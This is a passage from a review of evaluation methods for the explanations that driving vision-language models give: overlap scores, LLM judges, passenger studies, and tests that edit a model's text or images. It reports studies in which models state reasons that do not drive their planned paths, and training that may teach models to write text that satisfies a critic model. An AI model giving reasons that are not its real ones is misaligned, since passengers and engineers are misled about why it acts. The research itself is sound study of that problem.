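The rebuilt baseline often repeated words or stopped too early, as in "because the road is". Such faults break up four-word sequences and trigger the penalty for short texts, so fixing them can multiply a BLEU score close to zero. METEOR, another overlap score, rose only from 10.47 to 15.95, a factor of 1.5. Most of the 7.7-fold rise in BLEU therefore seems to come from a baseline that often left sentences unfinished.

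On the London recordings in SAX, the same two changes together lowered the explanation score from 41.11 to 37.84. The unmodified model scored over a hundred times higher on SAX than on BDD-X, mainly because SAX uses standard sentences.

### Language models as judges

A judge that compares meanings should reject the sentence about the green light and accept "since the signal is against it". Marcu and colleagues trained a small language model, Lingo-Judge, to judge answers to the LingoQA questions this way. It takes a question, a human answer and a model's answer, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, and the model's answer gets the higher of the two resulting probabilities.

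To test it, Marcu's group had people score the answers of 17 models. They then compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Correlation with people's ranking | Single answers marked correctly | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo-Judge | 0.950 | 95.0% | 10.5 s |
| GPT-4 | 0.941 | 90.6% | 812 s |
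| METEOR | 0.876 | not applicable | 8 s |
| CIDEr | 0.853 | not applicable | 0.2 s |
| BLEU | 0.835 | not applicable | 0.1 s |

It is easier to rank systems than to mark single answers, because many errors cancel out when averaged over hundreds of answers. Even BLEU ranks the systems fairly well. Lingo-Judge marks 95% of single answers correctly, so it would make about 25 mistakes on the 500 test questions. That is accurate enough to track a model during training, but an investigator studying one explanation would need a person to check it.

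Lingo-Judge was also trained on the same questions and reference answers that the benchmark uses, so it may be less accurate on other driving questions. It doesn't receive the video, so it can only compare the model's answer with the annotator's. If the annotator wrote "because the light is red" and the model answers "because the SUV ahead is braking", both may be true, but Lingo-Judge can't check whether the SUV is braking.

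Later results from outside driving show that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the task. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, BLEU and similar scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgments for ranking systems on text questions. Model judges reached only about 0.6 to 0.8 on single answers, but they remained about as reliable on questions about images, where the other scores became much less reliable. *VākQA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini on spoken questions in Telugu, and below 0.5 for word-overlap scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), four open models that judged translations in low-resource languages correlated at only 0.22 to 0.46 with people on single items.

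Anyone using a model judge for driving explanations therefore has to measure its agreement with people on those explanations first. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the closest figure for driving reasons, 92% agreement between GPT-5 and people, but this was on true-or-false questions about training labels.

### Plausible answers to a black picture

A model judge may also give high marks to an answer that would suit almost any scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a benchmark that tests for this by damaging or removing the image. It has 20,498 questions, mostly based on the DriveLM dataset, and 17 conditions. One uses the normal images, fifteen add faults such as fog, darkness or a failed camera, and one replaces the images with black ones. Xie's group tested 12 VLMs and used GPT-3.5 to mark the answers against detailed instructions.

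GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 on planning questions with the normal images and 73.2 with black ones. On questions about what other road users would do next, it scored 51.3 with the normal images and 49.1 with black ones. The camera images therefore added only 2.6 points to the planning score.

Multiple-choice questions rule out the possibility that the judge merely favored fluent text. On questions about the movements of other road users, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without, compared with 33% for guessing. It had some help, because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, and a model can guess from these which way a car is probably moving.

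But Qwen2-VL-72B's score on the same questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the images were black, so it had evidently been using them. People's score on questions about the recording car's own behaviour also fell when the images were damaged, from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3.

The dataset contributes to the problem. "Going straight" is the right answer to 78.6% of the original DriveLM questions about the car's behaviour, so a model can do well by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers for DriveBench, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage.

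Some of the models could detect a problem with the image, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. When the question referred to the darkness, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 13 points. Xie and colleagues found that such prompts led models to give more uncertain answers, including that the image didn't allow a conclusion. For a passenger, that would be a better answer than an invented reason.

The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and Xie's group favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. A developer can still easily test any current model by running the same questions with black images and publishing both scores. Scoring one fixed sentence on every clip, as Ben-Younes and colleagues did, is a similar check for CIDEr.

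### What raters can tell

Raters who watch the video will notice if an explanation calls a red light green, and they can accept a reason that the annotator didn't think of. Omeiza and colleagues, who recorded the London driving instructor, had 20 licensed drivers rate program-generated explanations for twelve four-second clips, three for each type of action. On average, 14 raters called the explanation fully correct for stops, but only 2.3 did for lane changes to the right.

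BLEU scores barely reflected this difference. Among the program's more certain predictions, explanations of stops had a BLEU-4 of 0.65 and explanations of right lane changes had 0.59. Those scores come from a larger test set than the twelve clips, and with only three clips per action, one bad clip has a large effect. Still, a developer who relied on BLEU would have thought the two kinds of explanation were about equally good.

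Ratings also depend on the question raters answer. For *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared explanations from two models side by side. They preferred UniDrive's explanations for usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness, in more than 74% of comparisons on each measure. The preference was strongest for trustworthiness, at 82.0%, when they were asked which AI they would trust more in their own car. They answered from the explanations alone, without seeing either system drive. The result shows that richer text can win trust, but not whether a car with that system would be trustworthy.

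### What explanations do to the people in the car

An early experiment tested whether it helps to tell people what the car is doing, why, or both. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a simulator for about half an hour. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for sudden obstacles. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

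The students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge. But running over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures to show an effect, with a p-value of about 0.01. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 6% of the time.

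Students who heard a reason also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, giving it 24.3 points, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4. The automatic braking was the same for everyone, so the higher ratings reflect the explanation rather than the car's performance.

The full message reportedly made people feel worst, though this is weaker evidence for short explanations than it looks. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but its test statistic, F(1, 60) = 5.90, corresponds to about 0.02. The printed averages also run in the opposite direction to the scale as the paper describes it. Finally, the participants still had to steer, so a passenger with nothing to do might well prefer the longer message.

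In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each as passengers in a fully automated car, simulated in virtual reality. On one ride the spoken explanations used vague terms, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a lorry, which would have hidden most recognition errors. On the other two rides the explanations were specific, and mistakes such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist appeared in 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove safely and obeyed the rules on every ride.

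| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Frequent mistakes in the explanations raised anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with either of the other rides. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to keep checking the car's decisions because of the wrong explanations.

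The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference from the nearly error-free ride is 0.04 points and isn't significant. It is more worrying that vague explanations may keep passengers calm regardless of how well the car recognises its surroundings. A manufacturer could then make passengers feel equally safe by improving the recognition system or, much more cheaply, by replacing "cyclist" with "vehicle" in the explanations.

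*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) reported that specific explanations increased passengers' wish to take over even with 5% errors. It seems to describe two of the three rides in the 2024 analysis, with the same 39 people, so it isn't independent evidence. The 2024 analysis reports a significant difference in that wish only between the ride with vague explanations and the one with 50% errors.

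*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies. In an online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, each in three versions with identical driving. In one version the explanation was correct, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another it gave the right action but the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third both the action and the reason were wrong.

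| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take over | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the car's driving by about 1.5 points, although the driving hadn't changed. Confidence was 0.45 points lower when the explanation described an action that would have made the car crash than when the mistake about the action was harmless.

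The loss of confidence in the driving, which Kaufman and colleagues call surprising, is partly reasonable. A video shows only one successful manoeuvre, and a viewer who hears a pedestrian called a "cyclist" has some reason to doubt that the car will handle the next one well. The doubt would be misplaced if a separate captioning model had made the mistake, but a passenger can't know that.

All the wrong reasons in this experiment contradicted what people could see. If a car brakes at a red light because of another car's brake lights, the explanation "because the light is red" looks correct to a passenger and would probably have been rated like a correct one. Visible errors reduce trust, so developers have a strong incentive to remove them, but passengers' ratings give them little incentive to remove wrong reasons that look right.

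Passengers may trust a car somewhat more just because it gives explanations, whatever they contain. Omeiza's group cites research in which explanations with no useful content had positive effects, so it didn't include a ride without explanations. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), participants said which seat they would choose in a self-driving car with and without explanations. Among those whose choice changed, 83.3% changed because they felt more relaxed with explanations. The question described no difference in how the car would drive.

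None of the three driving experiments included a car that drove badly. Kaufman and colleagues removed three scenarios because the car had made a mistake, such as speeding. The results therefore can't show whether explanations help passengers tell a car that drives well from one that drives badly, which they need to know. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations failed to make up for poor performance.

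### Explaining a whole trip: how much, and when

The rides in Omeiza's 2024 study come closest to a test of explanations for a whole trip. Passengers heard 22 to 24 specific explanations in about four and a half minutes, or one every 11 to 12 seconds, then rated the whole ride. At that rate, a half-hour commute would have more than 150 announcements. The rides were too short to show whether passengers would get used to the announcements or switch them off.

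Each announcement covered a single event, such as a red light or a motorbike crossing the lane, so the ratings reflect how passengers felt about a series of short explanations. They don't show whether anyone could have understood an explanation that linked a lane change to an exit a minute later.

The passengers could also press a button whenever an explanation or a decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 1.6 times on the ride with few errors and 4.9 times on the ride with many. On a longer trip, the presses would show which moments needed a better explanation, which a single rating at the end can't do.

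Koo's simulator drive lasted longer but had far fewer messages, because the car spoke only when it was about to brake for something unexpected. That seems a sensible default for passengers too, but the experiment didn't compare different numbers of messages. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses a language model to decide when a passenger needs an explanation. Passengers might choose different moments, so a trial would have to compare the model's choices with theirs.

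The London instructor's commentary suggests another way to save words. When several things were happening, he picked the most relevant one, and he described his general habits early in the drive. Omeiza and colleagues therefore propose that a car should tell passengers its driving preferences at the start of a ride. A car that has already announced its exit and preferred lane would need few or no words when it changes lanes.

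The content of an account is harder to judge than its length. BLEU and CIDEr need a reference text, and two good accounts of the same half-hour drive might mention different events. A model judge or a rater could instead check each statement against a log of the drive, including the planned route, and note which important events are missing.

Passengers' understanding needs a separate test. A researcher could pause the ride, ask passengers what the car will do at the next junction and why, and compare their answers with what the car then does. Some rides should include poor driving, because useful explanations should make passengers less confident in the car on those rides and more confident on the good ones.

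## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Raters and passengers can't tell whether a reason that fits the scene affected the driving. Researchers test this with interventions, changing the text or the images and checking whether the planned path changes.

Suppose a car driven by a VLA approaches a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The model writes "Stop because a pedestrian is crossing" and plans a path that stops. An engineer could replace the sentence with "Continue because the crossing is clear". If the model still plans to stop, the sentence probably didn't produce the plan. The engineer could also erase the pedestrian from the images. If the car still stops, either the pedestrian wasn't the reason or the red light was enough on its own.

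### How an intervention works

Kim's attention alignment was an early attempt to make explanations faithful, but it didn't test whether they were. Newer tests of faithfulness come from research on language models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), for example, describes cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting an error, and checking whether the final answer changes.

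A driving model's answer is a path, and almost any change to the input moves a path slightly. Researchers therefore need a way to decide how much movement matters. Manalu and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They replace the model's text, keep the images and all other inputs the same, and have the model plan again.
2. They repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning, and subtract the movement it causes.
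3. They blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves, which gives them a scale for each model.
4. They restore the cameras, erase the object that the model named as its reason, and let the model write a new explanation and plan a new path.

For the first two steps, the effect of an edit is

effect = D(edited, own) − D(paraphrase, own),

where "own" is the path the model plans with its own text, and D is the average distance between two paths. The calculation is the same as for ADE, but it compares two plans from one model, so a large value means a large change and not a large error. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.6 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, the effect is 20% of the camera effect.

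Tang and colleagues add that the edited text has to remain something the model could plausibly have written, because a model may react to strange input for reasons unrelated to its meaning. They also say researchers should judge the result only at the level of detail the text gives. For example, "Yield to the cyclist" should change whether the car yields, but it doesn't determine the car's exact path.

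### What happened when the text changed

Manalu's group tested AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models on 799 DriveLM scenes and 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset. They deleted the explanation text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed its stated decision in three different ways. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right" for a truck on the left. The table gives the effects as percentages of the camera's effect.

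| Change to the text | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | ORION, DriveLM | Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19 | 26 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Replaced with filler | 17 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 8 | 10 | −1 | 15 | 19 |
| Decision negated with a template | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Decision copied from another scene | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

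AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing text than to a changed decision. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did, so its path seems to depend on having some text in that position, but not on which decision the text states. Alpamayo-R1 responds clearly to only one of the three changed decisions, while Alpamayo-1.5 responds to all three. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision had an effect of 19.46%, the largest in the study for a change in meaning.

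Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between text and driving is weak. The evidence is good for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the conclusion depends on how far a faithful model's path would move. Its score, 19.46% of the camera effect, corresponds to 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end of the path. If a nudge moves a car half a metre to one side, reversing it should move the path by no more than a metre, or about 30% of the camera effect, so even a model that followed its text exactly couldn't score higher on that edit. Changing "stop" to "continue" should move the path much further. Without a breakdown by type of decision, it is hard to know what score a faithful model would get.

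A more troubling result is that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its planned path hardly more than rewording the text did. The model can evidently follow a changed decision in the text, but it plans almost the same path without any text. The text may therefore contribute little in ordinary driving, even though a wrong text could mislead the model.

### What happened when the object disappeared

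Editing the text mainly tests the action description. If someone changes "Stop because a pedestrian is crossing" to "Stop because the light is red", a model that uses its text should still stop, so we can't tell from its path which reason was real. Removing the pedestrian from the images tests the justification.

Manalu's group did this for 425 combinations of model and scene. They used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded cases where traces of the object remained. None of the three models tested this way still named the missing object after the edit, which is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images and not from what such explanations usually mention.

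The planned path doesn't always change when the stated reason does. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked all the cases by hand and report that such mismatches occur, but they don't report how often, or how far the paths moved on average. The missing figure most useful for judging justifications is how often the car's plan changes when its stated reason disappears.

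A complete test would also remove objects that the model didn't name. If erasing a parked car on the far side of the road moves the path as much as erasing the pedestrian, the pedestrian had no special role. Chembu and colleagues' labels could help choose such objects, because they distinguish objects that affect the car from ones that are merely visible.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

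Manalu's group also ran a simpler check without changing anything. They selected scenes where the model's text specified left or right, and looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
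| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results are at about chance level. The models seem to write "left" or "right" regardless of where they are going, but the shape of the road could produce the same result.

The printed Alpamayo examples are small nudges within or near a lane, but a path's endpoint also depends on how the road bends. On a bend of radius R, a car that follows its lane for a distance s ends up about s²/(2R) to the side. At 50 km/h, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path is 89 metres long, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres would move its endpoint 7.9 metres to one side. Even a radius of 4 kilometres, which most drivers would consider straight, moves it by about a metre. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend would count as contradicting its text, and so might a car that nudges left and returns to its lane before the path ends.

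In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tell their labelling model that a path on a curving road "sweeps sideways even for pure lane-keeping", so a sideways offset alone isn't evidence of a manoeuvre. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for the road's shape.

Curvature could therefore explain much of the Alpamayo result, though nobody has shown that it does. The text edits could settle the question. If a researcher changes "nudge left" to "nudge right" in the same scene, the road's curve is the same for both plans, so any sideways difference between them comes from the text. Manalu's group made such edits but reported only how far the paths moved, not in which direction.

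AutoVLA's high agreement could also come from the driving instruction the model receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn, without either influencing the other. A gap of seven metres between endpoints suggests that many of the model's scenes are turns.

### Agreement without influence

Nguyen and colleagues found a clear case of this with ORION. Their benchmark, VLADriveBench, measures how well a model's text agrees with its driving and what happens when the text changes. They ran ORION and the Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. Three language models classified the driving action recommended in each text, and their classifications were in almost perfect agreement with human labels for 200 texts.

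ORION's text and driving agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the obstacle or signal. Agreement was sometimes much lower for Alpamayo-1.5, such as 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. This is partly because the Alpamayo models brake early and are already crawling when they get close to the obstacle. The text then still contains an instruction to slow down, even though the car has already done so.

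That result alone would suggest that ORION gives the more honest explanations. Nguyen's group then replaced the text at every step and left the images unchanged. As a control, they first put the model's own text back through the same procedure, which changed the paths by less than two millimetres, if at all.

Nguyen's group took a text that ORION had written just before braking on an empty city street, though the text recommended keeping the same speed. When they inserted it into every step of another run, the planned path became shorter in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres at three seconds. Putting the text's words in random order shortened the path in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Replacing the whole text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it in 90.4% of steps, by 0.85 metres.

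ORION drove faster when given warnings that should have slowed it down. It averaged 6.45 m/s with its own text, 8.17 m/s with a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, and 8.18 m/s with a text about a red light. The text does influence ORION's path, but through word patterns that have little to do with meaning. ORION's text and driving probably agree because both depend on the same images.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 with disturbed sensor input. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the disturbance changed the model's explanation, and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The same caution applies to this result, because fog that hides a pedestrian can change both the explanation and the path directly, so the difference doesn't show that one controls the other.

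Alpamayo-1.5 responded in the expected direction. On an empty road, the text "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the planned path by 0.39 metres at two seconds. A similar text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the car drove for 5.9 seconds with the stationary-car text inserted, the text reduced its progress by 20.1 metres.

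However, both braking texts begin with "Stop", so the model may have obeyed the command without taking the obstacle into account. A text that mentions a pedestrian in the lane but gives no instruction would test whether mentioning an obstacle is enough to make the model brake.

Nguyen and colleagues then reversed the test by putting a real obstacle on the road and inserting text describing a clear road. Without the inserted text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect and Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time. The text seems to influence the model's driving only when the visual evidence is weak.

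When a model bases its driving on its written reasons, its explanations can be more faithful, but a mistake in the text can also cause a crash. ORION is less exposed to such mistakes because its driving doesn't depend on what the text means, but this also makes its explanations unreliable.

### How the two studies fit together

Manalu's group found that a rewritten decision had no effect on ORION but meaningless filler did. Nguyen's group got similar results on ORION with shuffled and repeated words.

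Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues seem to disagree about Alpamayo-1.5. The first group calls the coupling between text and plan weak, while the second calls the text strongly causal. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Nguyen's group moved each plan by about 0.4 metres at two seconds, and Manalu's rewritten decisions moved each plan by an average of 0.64 metres over 6.4 seconds. Both changes are small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. But a car makes a new plan many times a minute, and if each plan is a little shorter than the last, the car soon slows considerably. The 20 metres come from a whole series of plans, whereas Manalu's figure describes a single plan.

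The roads also differed. Nguyen's group used empty simulated streets that looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, so the images probably gave the model less useful information than usual. The group therefore treats the size of the effect as an upper limit. Manalu's group used real recordings in the format Alpamayo was built for. Nguyen's tests were also about speed, while many of Manalu's examples are about steering, and the model may follow its text more closely for one than for the other.

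In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with others that called for incompatible behaviour, and the path didn't change at all. One scene can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the influence Nguyen's group found isn't always present.

Both larger studies found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to its text more consistently than R1. The two braking texts shortened R1's planned path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and path, but they list other differences between the two models too.

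### Planning that survives without the reasons

If the text contributes so little, something else must determine the path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training versions of the same model with different inputs. They made about 50,000 training examples from real drives and had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each recorded path. Each version then planned three seconds ahead in 14 types of situation.

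| What the model had | Score on recordings | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, and it wrote reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route, no reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only, no images or reasons | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only, and it wrote reasons | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model drove just as well without written reasons, and even without images. Its score fell only when it lost the written description of the car's speed, recent positions and route. Song and colleagues propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", that current training produces reasoning text as a by-product of planning, not as a step towards the plan. Reinforcement learning didn't help, and the version trained with it scored 92.3 on recordings.

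Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model uses its text. They are right about the table above, but Song's paper also includes a direct test. When Song's group replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score on recordings fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This result isn't conclusive either, because the score measures how good a path is, and the model could have switched to a different path that scored about as well.

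The more informative test changed the car's reported motion. Song's group added a sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed, although the images showed no such movement. The end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the added speed would have carried the car. They also mirrored the car's recent positions, so a past drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model still gave reasons for a left turn, which matched the images, but planned a right turn. Song's group found this contradiction in every sample they inspected, but they don't say how many they inspected.

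For these models, the true explanation of many paths would be something like "because the car was already moving this way", which wouldn't satisfy a passenger and isn't something an annotator would write.

The hypothesis probably doesn't hold equally for every model. If a model can score 92.9 without images, the test contains few situations where it has to react to anything, and so few where reasons could help. Song's group also trained its own versions of general-purpose models. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model trained with a reward for matching its text, responds to that text at least some of the time.

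### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the connection through training. Their model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision about speed and steering such as "yield" and "lane keeping", and finally the path. They check five links:

- whether the description fits the image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
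- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification directly.

Each check gives 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one. The explanation's overall score is the product of the five results, so a single failure makes it 0.

Foutter's group argues that a faithful model must pass every check, but that passing doesn't prove a model is faithful. They define an explanation as faithful if each step produces the next and the path comes only from the last step. A perfect judge would find no inconsistent link in such an explanation, so the score would be 1. But a model could also compute its path straight from the images and separately write a sensible explanation, which might pass all five checks without having influenced the path.

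The first half of the argument holds only if each step also follows the meaning of the one before. ORION's path depends on its text, but text about a pedestrian makes it drive faster, so it would fail the checks. The definition is also too strict for any practical car to satisfy. It requires the path to depend only on a decision such as "yield", which doesn't include the distance to the crossing, so a real planner also has to use the images.

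To run the checks on many examples, Foutter's group had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 explanations, then trained a smaller critic model, Pinocchio, on the labels. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's labels matched Gemini's about 87% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, the driving model then received a reward for a small path error and for explanations that Pinocchio rated consistent. The reward for each link is the logarithm of the probability that Pinocchio assigns to "consistent". A probability of 0.9 lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, whereas 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so fixing obvious contradictions raises the reward most. The table compares this reward with two others on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The training scenes came from the United States.

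| | Path error only | Path error and agreement with reference reasoning | Path error and Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision follows | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out the decision | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
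| ADE | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent explanations from 43.4% to 61.4%, while path error grew by less than 4%. That seems a good trade for an engineer who wants explanations that match the driving. A simpler reward for matching reference reasoning produced most of the same gain and worked better for the links that depend on the image. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce explanations that Gemini rates highly.

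Explanations can become more consistent without becoming more faithful. The model may have learned to plan from its text, or to write text that better describes a plan it makes anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't edit the finished model's text to find out which it had learned, although the procedure Manalu's group used would fit their design.

Foutter and colleagues tested their model on 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both text and path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judged by path alone, Foutter's model responded in about 21 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in ten, which is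 better evidence of an improvement in driving. But these models differ in much more than Pinocchio, and Foutter's model responded in 16 scenes when trained only on path error.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead changes the training labels. A rule-based planner produces the path and a record of the rules, safety checks and scores that led to it, and a program turns that record into reasoning text. The text therefore describes how the planner chose the path, but, as with SimLingo's commentary, it may not describe how the model trained on it makes decisions. Testing that would require the same interventions as for any other model.

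### Testing reasons from minutes earlier

These tests all cover a single plan or a few seconds of driving. If the stated reason is something that happened minutes earlier, an engineer would first have to work out how it could still affect the car.

In the example of the car that keeps to 100 km/h because of a sign it passed three minutes ago, a model with two seconds of history no longer has the sign in its input. The sign may still have an effect if it made the car settle at 100 km/h and the model now simply continues at the current speed. Song's results suggest that models readily continue in this way. "Because of the sign" would then be true of the trip but not of the current decision. The difference matters when something disturbs the car's speed. After overtaking a lorry at 110 km/h, a car whose model retains the limit will return to 100, but one that only continues at its current speed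 may not.

Testing this takes two interventions. First, the engineer removes the sign from the images when the car passes it and lets the car drive on, to find out whether the sign affected the trip. Second, the engineer leaves the drive unchanged and edits the stored record just before the decision, for example by changing 100 to 80, to find out whether the model still uses the sign. The second test requires a model that keeps a record and uses it for planning. AD-Memo does this with its notes, but only for 20 seconds.

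The first test has to be closed-loop, because the later frames of a recorded drive still come from a car that obeyed the sign. The control with the model's own text also becomes harder, because a tiny difference in one plan can put the car behind a different lorry a minute later. Each version would have to run several times to show how much the drive varies without any edit.

Comparing the paths point by point would also stop making sense over a long drive. In Nguyen's test, the cars were 20 metres apart after six seconds, and after three minutes they might be at different junctions. It would be better to compare events, such as whether the car returned to 100 km/h or moved right before its exit. Tang and colleagues advise judging a change at the level of the manoeuvre, which is even more important for a long drive than for a single plan.

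Long drives also contain more situations in which several reasons are each enough to explain the car's decision. A second speed limit sign may follow the first, and the traffic may be moving at 100 km/h anyway. Removing one sign would then not change the car's speed, although the sign was a real reason. The engineer would have to remove the possible reasons separately and then together. If the car changes its speed only when both signs are gone, either sign was enough, and an explanation that names one of them is incomplete but not false.

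Testing only the system's stated reasons keeps the number of runs manageable. For a ten-minute drive with 55 events and one stated reason per event, repeating each test ten times would take 550 edited runs, or about 92 hours of simulated driving. Testing all 1,485 pairs of events the same way would take 2,475 hours, but it would also reveal causes missing from the stated reasons.
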